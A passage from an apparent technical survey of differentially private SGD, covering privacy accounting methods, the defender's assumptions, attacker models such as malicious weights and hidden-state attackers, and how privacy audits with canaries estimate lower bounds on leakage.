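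For the run above, q² times the number of steps is 1, and e^(1/16) − 1 is 0.0645. At λ = 19, A_total is about 0.0645 × 190 = 12.3, and ln(1/δ) is 11.5. Dividing their sum by 19 gives ε ≈ 1.25, and the smaller terms raise this to 1.26. Other values of λ give a larger ε, such as 2.5 at λ = 5 and about 1.4 at λ = 32.

Abadi and colleagues compared their accountant with strong composition, the formula by Dwork, Rothblum and Vadhan that was the best general method in the literature they had. The values of ε are for q = 0.01, σ = 4 and δ = 10⁻⁵:

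| Epochs | Steps | Strong composition | Moments accountant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10,000 | 9.34 | 1.26 |
| 400 | 40,000 | 24.22 | 2.55 |

Both columns describe the same training with the same noise. But at ε = 9.34, an attacker with a false-positive rate of 0.1% could detect the record almost every time without violating the guarantee, while at ε = 1.26 the same attacker could detect it at most 0.35% of the time.

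Steinke explains that the older method greatly overestimates the privacy loss because it cuts off a tail twice. It cuts off the tail of the Gaussian loss to get an (ε, δ) pair for one step, applies the sampling theorem to that pair, and then cuts off a second tail when it composes the steps. Each cut adds a factor of about √ln(1/δ). The moments accountant keeps a detailed description of the loss through all the steps and cuts off the tail only once, at the end.

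The general theorem in the 2016 paper says that, for ε below a constant times q²T, it is enough to choose

σ ≥ c · q · √(T · ln(1/δ)) / ε

for some constant c. So halving ε requires about twice the noise, and four times as many steps roughly double ε, as the table shows. The formula also explains a trade-off in choosing the lot size. For a fixed privacy budget and σ, q√T has to stay constant, so halving the lot size allows four times as many steps and twice as many epochs. But smaller lots have relatively more noise in each step. In Abadi and colleagues' experiments the best lot size was roughly √n.

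### Later accountants

The moments accountant gives only an upper limit, and later work has brought that limit closer to the true value. *Rényi Differential Privacy* (Mironov, 2017) turned the same idea into a privacy definition that bounds the Rényi divergence between the outputs on neighbouring datasets. The divergence of order λ + 1 is A(λ)/λ. Mironov and colleagues then worked out how to compute this divergence accurately for DP-SGD at every order above 1, not just at whole numbers. They also proved that the comparison made above, with the mixture in the numerator, always gives the larger divergence of the two directions, so the program needs to compute only that one.

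Converting Rényi guarantees into a trade-off curve still loses some precision. Riess, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal conversion from Rényi Differential Privacy to f-Differential Privacy*, found the best possible rule for this conversion. Getting a better curve than this rule gives requires knowing more about the algorithm than its Rényi guarantees.

Numerical accountants avoid the problem by tracking the full distribution of the privacy loss. They divide the range of possible losses into small intervals and calculate the probability of each. The distribution of a sum of independent losses is the convolution of their distributions, and *Computing Tight Differential Privacy Guarantees Using FFT* (2019) calculates it with the fast Fourier transform. This turns the convolution of 10,000 identical distributions into raising a list of numbers to the power of 10,000. The accountant then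 reads off δ for any ε from the exact formula

δ = average of max(0, 1 − e^(ε − Z))

*Numerical Composition of Differential Privacy* (Gopi, Lee and Wutschitz, 2021) made the method much faster and gave upper and lower bounds on ε that are nearly equal. In its test case, with q = 0.001 and σ = 0.8, the Rényi accountant considerably overestimated ε, while an approximation based on Gaussian DP considerably underestimated it. Underestimating ε is more dangerous, because a hospital would then promise its patients more privacy than they have. For the 100-epoch run above, a full calculation gives an ε of about 0.95 instead of 1.26.

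McKenna and colleagues call such gains "free" utility because a developer with a fixed target for ε can add less noise without changing anything else. Gopi and colleagues estimate that lowering ε from 2 to 1 can allow four times as many epochs on the same privacy budget.

Numerical accountants don't always give the tightest bound, though. Bok (2026), in *Can Rényi Accountants Beat Lossless Accountants for DP-SGD?*, studied fixed-size lots under the replacement definition. A numerical accountant needs a single pair of distributions that is at least as bad as the real outputs at every ε, while a Rényi accountant can choose a different pair for each order. In some settings, this freedom outweighs the precision lost in converting the Rényi bound to (ε, δ). The best accountant therefore depends on the sampling method and the definition of neighbours, and one made for a different setting can give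 a badly wrong ε. Lebeda, Regehr and colleagues (2024), in *Avoiding Pitfalls for Privacy Accounting of Subsampled Mechanisms under Composition*, give settings where ε is about 1 with Poisson sampling but above 10 with fixed-size lots.

### The first results

Before DP-SGD, a privacy guarantee for a neural network could be almost meaningless. Abadi and colleagues calculated that an earlier system by Shokri and Shmatikov had a total privacy loss of several thousand per participant on MNIST, a standard collection of 70,000 images of handwritten digits. They tested their own method on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, which has 60,000 small colour photographs of things like ships and cats, and got these accuracies at δ = 10⁻⁵:

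| Dataset | No privacy | ε = 0.5 | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.3% | 90% | 95% | – | 97% |
| CIFAR-10 | 80% | – | 67% | 70% | 73% |

The software could not clip gradients for the convolutional layers of the CIFAR-10 models, so the team trained those layers on a separate dataset, CIFAR-100, which it treated as public. It trained only the remaining layers on the private images. The 80% is for a non-private model built in the same way. Training every layer of this network without privacy gave about 86%, and the best models of the time reached about 96.5%. These figures are now only of historical interest, and a later section covers how much accuracy private training loses today.

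More encouragingly, adding hidden units did not reduce accuracy on MNIST, even though each extra weight receives its own noise. The private models also did almost as well on new images as on their training images, a good sign because the simplest membership attack exploits any gap between the two.

Another differentially private method was more accurate than DP-SGD on MNIST. Papernot, Abadi and colleagues (2016), in *Semi-supervised Knowledge Transfer for Deep Learning from Private Training Data*, divided the private data among many "teacher" models and had them vote, with added noise, on labels for non-private images. A "student" model trained with those labels reached 98.0% accuracy at ε = 2.04 and the same δ. Unlike DP-SGD, this method requires suitable non-private data.

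### What the proof assumes

The derivation never uses the network's architecture or the shape of its loss function. It also treats every noisy gradient as published, so it covers an attacker who watches the whole training run. But it depends on the following premises.

1. Each gradient comes from one example. If an example also affected the gradients of others in its lot, removing it would change several terms of the sum, and the sensitivity could be far above C.

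2. Clipping really limits every example's gradient to length C at every step. This includes odd cases such as a gradient that contains an invalid number, which McKenna and colleagues' library handles separately.

3. The noise has the stated size, is independent at every step and in every coordinate, and stays secret. Anyone who can predict it can subtract it and recover the exact sum.

4. The program draws each lot in the way the accountant assumes, and the attacker does not learn who was in it. Abadi and colleagues themselves assumed Poisson sampling but, for efficiency, shuffled the data and cut it into lots, a substitution that McKenna and colleagues say invalidates the guarantee.

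5. The starting weights do not depend on the private data. They can otherwise be anything, since each step's guarantee holds whatever weights it starts from.

6. The accounting includes every other use of the data, such as an earlier round of training. On MNIST, for example, Abadi and colleagues first compressed the images using patterns found in the training set, so they added noise to that calculation too and counted its cost. They also fixed the noise and the number of steps in advance. A developer who tries a hundred settings on the private data and publishes the best model has used the data a hundred times, and the ε of the final run alone does not cover that.

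## What the attacker may control and what the defender must trust

The DP-SGD proof assumes almost nothing about the attacker. Its premises all concern the defender, namely how the hospital's program clips, samples and adds noise, and what else the hospital releases.

### The attacker the proof allows

Suppose an attacker wants to know whether a certain patient's X-ray was in the training data. The attacker may already have the X-ray, every other record, the source code and all the settings. The attacker may also see every noisy update, although *How to DP-fy ML* (2023), a guide for practitioners, notes that developers commonly use DP-SGD mainly to protect the final model. Unlimited computing power doesn't help either, since any calculation on the updates is post-processing.

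The attacker may even have written all the other records, a real possibility with crowdsourced data. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (Modi, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) proves that the privacy bound holds even when the training program drops or replaces records between steps based on the models so far, provided that neighbouring datasets remain neighbours. An attacker who rewrote all the other records after every update would therefore face the same bound.

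Researchers often test such bounds by planting a record, called a canary, and trying to detect it in the model. They usually design an image, but in some tests they set the canary's gradient directly, which few real attackers could do. The bound still covers this case, as Modi and colleagues note, because clipping limits the gradient's length wherever it came from.

*How to DP-fy ML* lists six places where an attacker could access the data: the raw records, the prepared training set, individual people's gradients, the intermediate models (or summed gradients), the final weights, and the model's predictions. DP-SGD protects the data from the intermediate models onwards. The first three places need ordinary security, such as encryption and restricted access. According to NIST's *Threat Models for Differential Privacy*, differential privacy does not protect the data if somebody hacks the server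 that holds the records.

### What the defender must get right

| Component | What the proof assumes | What fails if this is false |
|---|---|---|
| Holder of the raw data | Keeps the records and the noiseless sums secret | A thief or insider can read the records, whatever ε is |
| Preprocessing | Treats each record separately, or has its own privacy accounting | One record changes many others before training starts, so the true ε may be higher |
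| Starting weights | Do not depend on the private data | The weights may reveal records before the first private step |
| Model code | Computes each gradient from one example and puts data nowhere else | One record can change many gradients, or get out by another route |
| Clipping | Limits every gradient to length C | The noise is too small to hide the record |
| Noise | Has standard deviation σC and is fresh in every step and coordinate | The true ε is higher than the stated one |
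| Random number generator | Nobody can predict or reproduce its output | An attacker subtracts the noise and gets the exact sums |
| Sampling | Follows the accountant's rule, and the lots stay secret | The privacy gain from sampling shrinks or disappears |
| Accountant | Counts every step with the right formula | The stated ε is wrong |
| Other outputs | There are none, or ε includes their cost | A single exact number can reveal a record |
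| Other people's records | Nothing | Nothing |

Randomness is a weak point even in careful systems. A computer usually produces its noise by feeding a short secret number, the seed, into a fixed formula called a pseudorandom generator. An attacker with unlimited computing power could try every seed, subtract the resulting noise from the published sums and see which answer makes sense. The proof's guarantee against such an attacker therefore applies only to an ideal DP-SGD with true randomness. *Randomness Concerns When Deploying Differential Privacy* (2020) warns that a real system's privacy loss may be larger than claimed, but it also describes versions of the definition of differential privacy that assume an attacker with realistic computing power, and these work with a cryptographically secure generator.

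*Guidelines for Implementing and Auditing Differentially Private Systems* (2020) recommends such a generator and describes the Mersenne Twister, the default in many statistical libraries, as insecure for this purpose. Developers should also never save seeds or write them into the code, and parallel machines need different seeds. If two machines add identical noise to two different sums, subtracting one published result from the other removes the noise.

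Other outputs can be just as damaging. Suppose the hospital publishes a training log with the final model's exact average loss over all the training records. An attacker who knows every other record can calculate the average without the patient and compare it with the published one. If the two differ, the patient was in the data. The log therefore has no finite ε, even if the model was trained at ε = 1.

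McMahan, Andrew and colleagues (2018), in *A General Approach to Adding Differential Privacy to Iterative Training Procedures*, show how to release such numbers safely. The program limits each record's contribution to the number and adds noise, as it does for gradients. If the gradients have noise multiplier σ₁ and the extra number, computed on the same lot, has σ₂, the two together cost as much privacy as a single noisy sum with

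σ = 1 / √(1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²)

For example, the hospital might train with σ₁ = 4 and also publish how many examples in each lot the model got right, with σ₂ = 10. The combined multiplier is 3.71. In the 100-epoch run with q = 0.01, publishing these counts raises the moments accountant's ε from 1.26 to about 1.36. With 600 examples in a lot, the noise would typically shift the published accuracy by only a percentage point or two, so the increase in ε seems acceptable. The size of each lot also needs noise before it is published.

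Privacy accounting also often overlooks preprocessing, according to *Provable Privacy with Non-Private Pre-Processing* (Hu, Sanyal and Schölkopf, 2024). Suppose the hospital fills in missing blood pressures with the average over all patients. Removing one patient changes the average and therefore every filled-in record. DP-SGD then receives two datasets that may differ in hundreds of records, so its guarantee for neighbouring datasets no longer applies directly. Hu and colleagues calculate the additional privacy loss for several such procedures, including removing duplicates and rescaling.

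### A trainer with a reason to cheat

Noise makes models less accurate, so a company that promises DP training has a motive to do less than it promised. Ge, Qu and colleagues (2026) note in *Towards TEE-Certified DP* that it could skip or weaken the clipping, add less noise, reuse old noise, draw larger lots than declared, or follow the rules in only some of the training steps.

A regulator could demand proof that the training ran as declared. Zero-knowledge proofs can show this without revealing the data, but Ge and colleagues report an overhead of more than 1,000 times in some cases, even for models with only 10 million weights. Their system instead uses a trusted execution environment (TEE), a sealed area of a processor that can certify which program it is running. Training language models entirely inside a TEE took 8.0 to 9.2 times as long as ordinary private training. The system therefore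 uses ordinary graphics processors to compute, clip and add up the gradients, while the TEE keeps the weights, generates the noise and recomputes a random selection of the work. This adds only 4.4% to 14.9% to the time ordinary private training takes.

Random checks catch frequent cheating with high probability, but a company could still forge a few steps undetected. In the attacks that Ge and colleagues tried, forging fewer than 50 steps gained little or no accuracy and caused no measurable extra leakage, though they don't claim this holds for every possible attack. The certificate covers only the training, and the company still holds the raw records.

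### Malicious weights and malicious code

Hospitals often start from a model published by someone else, who may be an attacker. How much the attacker can do depends on whether they supplied only the weights or also the code.

Each step's guarantee holds whatever weights the step starts from, even if an attacker chose them. Malicious weights don't undermine the other premises either. They can give one record a very large gradient, but clipping cuts it to length C. They don't affect the size or secrecy of the noise or the choice of lots, because those parts of the program don't use the weights. They can't make one example's gradient depend on another example unless the model's code already mixes examples. The attacker may even design the weights around a particular patient's X-ray, stolen from somewhere else, as long as the weights would be the same whether or not the hospital trained on that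 X-ray.

Malicious weights might make a record's gradient overflow into an invalid number. If the clipping function failed to catch it, the whole sum would become invalid, and anyone who saw the result would know that the record had been included. The weights would trigger this leak, but the fault would lie in the clipping code, which failed to limit the gradient to length C.

So malicious weights can't break the bound, but they can bring real leakage close to it. The bound allows for a record that pushes the weights by the full length C in a direction that no other record affects. Ordinary records seldom do this, but an attacker who sets the weights can arrange it. *Privacy Backdoors* (Feng and Tramèr, 2024) achieved leakage that nearly matched the bound. A hospital that accepts ε = 8 hoping that the worst case won't occur should not start from a stranger's weights. At ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵,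 the detection rate would be at most 0.27% at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, as calculated earlier, even with malicious weights.

Malicious code can void the guarantee, because the theorem covers one particular algorithm and the code determines whether the computer runs it. Downloaded model code can mix the examples in a batch together, so that one record changes every clipped gradient. It can also copy a record into a part of the saved model that clipping and noise don't affect, or send the record over the internet. Malicious training code can leave out the noise, in which case the stated ε doesn't apply to the training that was run. *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* (2026) presents a model-code attack that needs no tampered weights.

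Malicious code doesn't always void the theorem. Suppose the hospital ran the downloaded model code on one example at a time, in an isolated environment with no memory of other examples, then used its own trusted program to clip each resulting gradient and add the noise. The theorem would still hold, even if the gradients were maliciously calculated, because its proof doesn't depend on the architecture or the loss function. But model code normally runs with the same access as the rest of the training program, rather than in isolation.

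### Weights that have already seen the records

The premise about starting weights is hard to check for large models because developers pretrain them on text from all over the web. *Position* (2022), which critiques private learning methods that rely on public pretraining, points out that this "public" data includes sensitive material, which a model may memorize and later leak.

Suppose a patient's notes leaked onto the web years ago and ended up in a model's pretraining data. A hospital now fine-tunes that model with DP-SGD at ε = 0.5 on its own data, which includes the same notes. Whether the guarantee holds for this patient depends on what "without the record" means. If the notes are removed only from the hospital's data, the starting weights are the same with or without them, so the bound holds and limits what the hospital's use of the notes adds to anything the weights already gave away.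 If the notes are also removed from the pretraining data, the starting weights differ too, and nothing limits how much they differ.

*TMI! Finetuned Models Leak Private Information from their Pretraining Data* (2023) measured how much such a model can still reveal. The researchers pretrained image models on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs, without any privacy protection, then used DP-SGD to fine-tune the final layer to sort photographs into broader categories. At ε = 0.5 and δ = 10⁻⁵, their attack, which could only query the fine-tuned model, detected 3.3% of the pretraining photographs at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. A guarantee covering both stages at that ε would have limited detection to 0.17%. DP-SGD made only a modest difference, since the attack detected 5.7% when fine-tuning had no privacy protection. In another experiment, about 1,000 photographs were in both datasets,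 and the attack detected these at rates comparable to those without privacy.

The researchers call private fine-tuning "blatantly non-private" when the pretraining and fine-tuning datasets overlap. That is fair from the patient's point of view, but the theorem has not failed. Its ε covers only the fine-tuning, and the pretraining was a separate use of the same record with no finite ε. A hospital that pretrains a model on its own patients and then fine-tunes it privately on the same people is in a worse position. Leaving a patient out of its data would change both stages, and the total ε across both stages has no limit either. In *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice*, a talk on Google's privacy library, Sinha, McKenna and colleagues (2026) state their aim narrowly, as protecting specific fine-tuning datasets from extraction.

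### Who adds the noise

In all these examples the hospital sees every record and adds the noise itself. This arrangement, called central DP, protects patients from everyone who sees the model but not from the hospital.

With local DP, each person randomizes their own record before sending it, as in the coin-flip survey, so a hacked or dishonest collector has only noisy data. This makes the results much less accurate. If 10,000 people each add noise with standard deviation 1 to a number, the noise in the total has a standard deviation of √10,000 = 100. A trusted collector could protect them equally well by adding noise with standard deviation 1 once, to the total. NIST notes that Apple used local DP to count emojis and got useful results only for the most popular ones, and that machine learning typically doesn't use local DP.

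Distributed DP recovers most of the lost accuracy. Each of n people adds noise with a standard deviation of only about 1/√n, and a cryptographic protocol or a TEE lets the collector see only the total, in which the noise has a standard deviation of 1. People no longer have to trust the collector, but they must trust the protocol and, to some extent, one another, because nobody's own noise is enough to protect them. If half of the participants secretly told the collector what noise they had added, the remaining noise would have a standard deviation of about 0.71. *SoK* (2025), a survey of data minimization, adds that distributed DP needs extra infrastructure.

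The choice matters especially in federated learning, where phones or hospitals keep their own data and send updates for a shared model to a server. If the server adds the noise, it sees each participant's update before the noise is added. Feng and Tramèr cite several attacks in which a dishonest server alters the shared model so that the participants' gradients reveal their training data. If the participants clip and randomize their own updates under local DP, the bound holds whatever weights the server sends.

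But they must then trust the program that does the clipping and randomizing, which often comes from the company that runs the server. Chourasia, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Apple's DifferentialPrivacy.framework*, reverse engineered the software that Macs use to randomize usage data before sending it to Apple. Five of the nine mechanisms they audited violated differential privacy, and these accounted for 87% of the data collection in one version of macOS and 68% in a later one. Some configurations switched off the local noise and relied on secure aggregation, so anyone with access to the pre-aggregation logs could see individual records.

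### The hidden-state attacker

Most developers publish only the final model. A hidden-state attacker sees that model but none of the intermediate updates. The DP-SGD bound also covers this attacker. Accurate models often need an ε so large that the bound guarantees little, so researchers hoped that it was far too pessimistic for this attacker.

An attacker who sees only the final model may learn less about a record because later steps add noise. Suppose the gradients don't depend on the current weights, and a record enters only the first of T lots. The record shifts the sum of gradients by at most C. Each step adds noise with standard deviation σC, so the total noise in the final weights corresponds to a standard deviation of σC√T. An attacker who saw the first update would face the bell-curve guessing game with μ = 1/σ, but one who sees only the final model faces it with μ = 1/(σ√T). At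 σ = 4 and T = 100, μ falls from 0.25 to 0.025.

If the record is in every lot, its shifts can add up to TC, and μ becomes √T/σ. Since μ is the same for an attacker who sees all the updates, hiding them gives no extra protection in this case.

According to *It's Our Loss* (2024), the first theorem about hidden updates covered a single pass over the data with a smooth, convex loss. A convex loss is shaped roughly like a single bowl, so suitably small training steps don't push two models apart. *Differentially Private Learning Needs Hidden State (Or Much Faster Convergence)* (2022) covers many passes but requires strong convexity, which makes each step pull the two models closer together. A record's old influence then fades, and the privacy loss levels off instead of growing with every step.

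Neural networks have non-convex losses, and a small early difference between two networks can grow. *It's Our Loss* constructs a loss function for which the final model reveals as much as all the updates together, so hiding the updates does not improve privacy for every loss. *Tighter Privacy Auditing of DP-SGD in the Hidden State Threat Model* (2024) suggests that hiding them may still help when the lots are small relative to the noise. *Differential Privacy of Gradient Descent on Perturbed Objectives* (2026) proves a guarantee for the final model alone by adding noise to the loss function instead of the steps, but relies on the structure of generalized linear models, such as logistic regression. A hospital that trains a neural network has good reason to keep its intermediate models secret, but it should still report the ε for an attacker who has seen them all.

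## Measuring the gap between the bound and actual leakage

The ε that a privacy accountant calculates is an upper limit on leakage. A privacy audit estimates a lower limit by attacking the training procedure and working out the smallest ε that would allow the attack to succeed as often as it did.

### From error rates to a lower bound

The auditor chooses a canary, such as a blank image with the label "pneumonia", then trains many models on the hospital's data plus the canary and equally many on the hospital's data alone. For each model, the auditor guesses whether the canary was in the training data, typically by checking whether the model's loss on the canary falls below a threshold. The auditor then calculates the true-positive and false-positive rates of these guesses.

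Every attack on an (ε, δ)-DP algorithm obeys the two limits on these rates given earlier. Solving them for ε gives

ε ≥ ln( (TPR − δ) / FPR ) and ε ≥ ln( (1 − δ − FPR) / (1 − TPR) )

and the larger of the two is the audited ε.

For example, Nasr, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Adversary Instantiation*, audited models they had trained on CIFAR-10 at a claimed ε of 4 and δ of 10⁻⁵. The canary was one more ordinary photograph, and the attacker could only query the final model. The attack detected the photograph in 1.7% of the models trained with it and raised a false alarm in 0.2% of the others. Taken at face value, these rates give ε ≥ ln(0.017/0.002), or about 2.1.

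But with 1,000 models of each kind, 0.2% is only two false alarms, and another thousand models might have produced six or seven. Auditors therefore use a Clopper–Pearson interval, which gives the range of underlying rates compatible with a count. At 95% confidence, the underlying false-positive rate could be as high as 0.72% and the underlying true-positive rate as low as 0.99%. These pessimistic values reduce the lower bound to about 0.3 (Nasr and colleagues report 0.31).

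The number of models also limits the lower bound on ε that an audit can certify. An attack that was right about all 1,000 models of each kind would certify only ε ≥ 5.60, because zero false alarms in 1,000 are compatible with a true rate of up to 0.37%. This limit rises with the logarithm of the number of models, so certifying ε ≥ 8 would take a perfect attack and about 11,000 models of each kind. The experiments with this one simple attack had already used 3,000 GPU-hours.

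### What a low result means

An audit can refute a claimed ε but can never prove one. If a company claims ε = 4 and an audit certifies that ε is at least 6, the claim is false unless the result is a statistical fluke, which the confidence level makes rare. If the audit certifies only that ε is at least 0.31, DP-SGD may protect the photograph much better than the proof guarantees, or a better attack may exist, and the audit can't distinguish between the two.

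*Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning* (Jagielski, Ullman and Oprea, 2020) compares audits to the code-breaking attempts that inform cipher design. A cipher that has survived many attempts deserves some confidence, but surviving them doesn't prove that it is secure.

In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Efficient, End-to-End, and Tight DP Auditing*, a review of 45 papers, Annamalai, Balle and colleagues (2025) write that when an auditor fails to refute a guarantee, users can be assured, at the chosen confidence level, that the software satisfies it. A failed attack at 95% confidence would then give 95% assurance, which seems wrong because the confidence level accounts only for chance in the training runs, not for attacks the auditor never tried. They also point out that a loose audit could pass software that leaks twice as much as promised.

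### Stronger attackers, tighter audits

Jagielski and colleagues tested whether DP-SGD is more private in practice than on paper. On a dataset of shopping records with a claimed ε of 4, ordinary membership inference gave an audited ε of only 0.04. They suspected that the canary, the record planted to test for leakage, was the reason. Attackers usually plant records with very large gradients, but clipping removes that advantage. So they found the direction in which the training data varied least, where even a small change is detectable, and planted up to eight copies of a record pointing that way. They gave it the label that the model rated least likely. The audited ε rose to 0.46, after dividing by the number of copies to get a figure for one record.

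The starting weights also affected the audited value. On pictures of T-shirts and trousers, again at a claimed ε of 4, it reached 0.89 when every run began from the same weights. When the starting weights were random and widely spread, it never exceeded 0.18. The proof doesn't account for random starting weights, so the claimed ε is the same in both cases.

Better accounting had cut the calculated ε of DP-SGD by a factor of more than 1,000 compared with adding up the ε of each training step. Jagielski and colleagues concluded that nobody should expect another gain of that size, because the leakage their attacks measured was within roughly a factor of ten of the bound.

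Nasr and colleagues closed the rest of the gap by giving the attacker more power, one ability at a time. The weakest attacker only queried the final model about an ordinary photograph. Stronger ones designed a malicious image, watched the intermediate models, redesigned the image as training went on, or set the canary's gradient directly. The strongest also chose the entire dataset. On MNIST at a claimed ε of 2, the audited ε for this attacker matched the claim. Better accounting therefore cannot lower the general bound much further without new assumptions about the attacker. Access to the intermediate models helped the attacker little more than access to the final one, so most of the increase in measured leakage seems to have come from control over gradients and data.

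*Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (Nasr et al., 2023) showed that DP-SGD can leak nearly as much as its bound allows on natural datasets when the attacker sees every update. Audits on datasets built to help the attacker had left this open, because such datasets may be useless for training a real model. The new audits needed only two training runs.

The saving comes from treating each training step as a separate experiment. The auditor inserts a gradient of length C as the canary and measures how far each noisy sum points in the canary's direction. The measurements scatter around C when the canary is in the lot and around zero when it isn't, with a standard deviation of σC in both cases. Thousands of steps give thousands of measurements, which the auditor uses to estimate the privacy of a single step. The auditor then uses the privacy accountant to combine the steps.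 Modi and colleagues count the 2021 and 2023 results as nearly tight, meaning, for instance, that the audited ε is within about 30% of the claimed one.

### Attackers who see only the final model

Most real attackers never see the training updates. In *Nearly Tight Black-Box Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning*, Annamalai and De Cristofaro (2024) showed that leakage can still come close to the bound when an attacker sees only the final model, if training starts from weights chosen to maximize leakage. At a claimed ε of 10, they measured an ε of about 7 when training on 1,000 records, and somewhat less on the full datasets.

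| Audit | Attacker sees | Attacker controls | Claimed ε | Audited ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jagielski and colleagues, shopping records | Final model | A few records | 4 | 0.46 |
| Nasr and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | Final model's predictions | Nothing | 4 | 0.31 |
| Nasr and colleagues, MNIST | Every update | Dataset and canary's gradient | 2 | About 2 |
| Annamalai and De Cristofaro, MNIST | Final model's predictions | Canary and starting weights | 10 | 7.21 (1,000 records), 6.48 (all) |
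| Annamalai and De Cristofaro, CIFAR-10 | Final model's predictions | Canary and starting weights | 10 | 6.95 (1,000 records), 4.96 (all) |

Cebere, Bellet and Papernot studied an intermediate case, the hidden-state attacker, who sees only the final model but may choose the canary's gradient. If the chosen gradient pushes on a single weight, for example, the auditor checks how far that weight has moved since the start of training. Experts disagree about how close this audit comes to the bound. Modi and colleagues list it as nearly tight, while Annamalai and colleagues classify it as not tight and suspect that the theory for this attacker needs improving. Both could be right, since an audit that recovers 70% of the claimed ε is impressive by the standards of 2020 but still leaves a gap.

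Annamalai and colleagues found just one tight audit of DP-SGD for an attacker who can plant only a real record and sees only the final model. It covered only logistic regression, a much simpler model than a neural network. A hospital is most likely to face this kind of attacker, and nobody knows how much of the gap is real privacy in that case.

### Shortcuts that inflate the result

Many published audits also certify less than they appear to. One common shortcut is to assume that the trade-off curve has the Gaussian form G_μ. Suppose an audit establishes a false-positive rate of at most 5% and a true-positive rate of at least 50%. The inequalities above give ε ≥ ln(0.5/0.05), or 2.3. Under the Gaussian assumption the same rates imply

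μ = Φ⁻¹(0.95) − Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 1.645

which corresponds to an ε of about 7.9 at δ = 10⁻⁵. The extra 5.6 comes entirely from the assumed shape of the curve, in a region where the auditor has seen no data.

The assumption is sound for a noisy sum without random sampling. But Modi and colleagues show by counterexample that the curve can fail to be Gaussian when the program samples its lots, or when the attacker sees only the last of several outputs. Both conditions apply to DP-SGD with a hidden-state attacker.

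Another shortcut is to try many thresholds on a set of models and report the best result from those same models, even though some threshold will do well by luck. Modi and colleagues point out that *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* itself calls this "technically not valid", although the practice has become common. Jagielski and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing the threshold on one set of models and measuring the error rates on another.

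Modi and colleagues audited MNIST models at a claimed ε of 10, using a blank image as the canary and 200 models of each kind. With both shortcuts, the audited ε was 3.71. It fell to 1.58 when they kept the Gaussian assumption but chose the threshold on half of the models. Without either shortcut, it ranged from 0.07 to 0.67, depending on how they split the models.

Annamalai and colleagues also list papers whose confidence intervals are invalid because they apply to a single point on the curve, while the audit searched the whole curve. The list includes both papers by Nasr's teams and the 2024 paper by Annamalai and De Cristofaro, who also co-wrote the review. The high values in the table above are therefore better read as estimates than as certified lower bounds. They are still good evidence that the attacks work, but a regulator accusing a company of a false claim would need the stricter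 numbers.

### Auditing in one training run

A large model may be too expensive to train even twice. *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* (Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski, 2023) uses many canaries in a single training run instead of training many models. The auditor prepares, say, 1,000 canaries and flips a coin for each to decide whether it goes into the training data. After training, the auditor scores every canary and guesses which ones were included, abstaining where the score is unclear.

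With δ = 0 and ε = 1, an auditor can guess a fair coin correctly at most 73% of the time, as calculated earlier, even if they know how all the other coins fell. If the auditor gets 90 of 100 guesses right, the lowest ε compatible with that result at 95% confidence is about 1.6, so ε = 1 is no longer believable.

The method takes little compute, but its estimates are loose because reducing each score to "in" or "out" discards how high the score was. As late as 2025, the best one-run audit of DP-SGD in the review by Annamalai and colleagues measured an ε of only about 4.5 when the claimed ε was 8.

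Agrawal, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Let's Ask Gauss*, keep the scores. They watch every update, measure how far it points in a canary's direction, add up these readings over all T steps and divide by √T. If the canary was absent, the score is only noise. If it was present, it adds C in about a fraction q of the steps. With C = 1, the two cases give approximately these bell curves:

| Canary | Mean score | Variance |
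|---|---|---|
| Absent | 0 | σ² |
| Present | q√T | σ² + q(1 − q) |

In the main experiment, with 2,500 steps, q = 0.082 and σ = 2.62, the means are 0 and 4.1, and both standard deviations are about 2.6. The curves overlap so much that the auditor can seldom tell from a single score whether its canary was in the data. But with thousands of scores, the auditor can estimate both curves precisely, and then takes the smallest ε that fits any pair of curves within a 95% confidence region.

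Agrawal and colleagues put 5,000 canaries into CIFAR-10, which lowered the model's accuracy by about one percentage point. At a claimed ε of 8, they got an audited value of 6.65. The 2023 method gave 3.33, and a later method by Mahloujifar, Melis and Chaudhuri, which uses trade-off curves, gave 4.70. Results changed little beyond 1,000 canaries, and 100 canaries gave a better result than the older methods achieved with nearly 2,500.

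This Gaussian assumption has better support than the one Modi and colleagues criticize, because it concerns a sum of thousands of small contributions that the auditor can observe. The assumption also requires the real photographs to contribute almost nothing in the canary's direction. The team checked this by comparing the real scores with 500 simulations that contained no photographs, and found differences only in the extreme tails, where there were few scores.

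A tighter audit catches more mistakes. Agrawal and colleagues deliberately broke the training program in three ways while it went on claiming ε = 8:

| Error | True ε | 2023 method | Mahloujifar and colleagues | Agrawal and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise set for half the actual clipping threshold | 21.98 | 5.54 | 9.40 | 15.84 |
| Twice as many steps as planned | 12.12 | 4.32 | 6.65 | 9.78 |
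| Twice the sampling rate that the accountant assumed | 18.88 | 5.53 | 9.37 | 16.16 |

An audit detects the error only if its result exceeds 8. The 2023 method missed all three errors, even though the true ε was almost three times the claim in one case. The method of Mahloujifar and colleagues missed the doubled steps, and the new method caught everything. All three errors leave the scores bell-shaped, though, so they suit it well. It also inserts canary gradients by hand, which bypasses the code that would normally compute them, and a mistake in that code could go unnoticed. (A later section covers the bugs that people have found in real libraries.)

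### Lowering the audited ε on purpose

In August 2026, Modi and colleagues changed the training to make existing attacks fail, rather than looking for a better attack. The ε they could prove stayed the same. After each epoch, their program ranks the records by how unusual they are under the current model, usually measured by the largest entry in the record's gradient. It then drops the five most unusual records in each class for the rest of the training. Over 100 epochs, this removes 8.3% of MNIST and 10% of CIFAR-10.

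The bound still holds when the program drops records between steps, provided that neighbouring datasets remain neighbours. This filter meets that condition because a record's score depends only on the record and the current model. Suppose three records score 5, 4 and 3, and a canary scores 9. If the program drops the top scorer, the dataset with the canary keeps 5, 4 and 3, and the one without it keeps 4 and 3, so the two still differ in one record.

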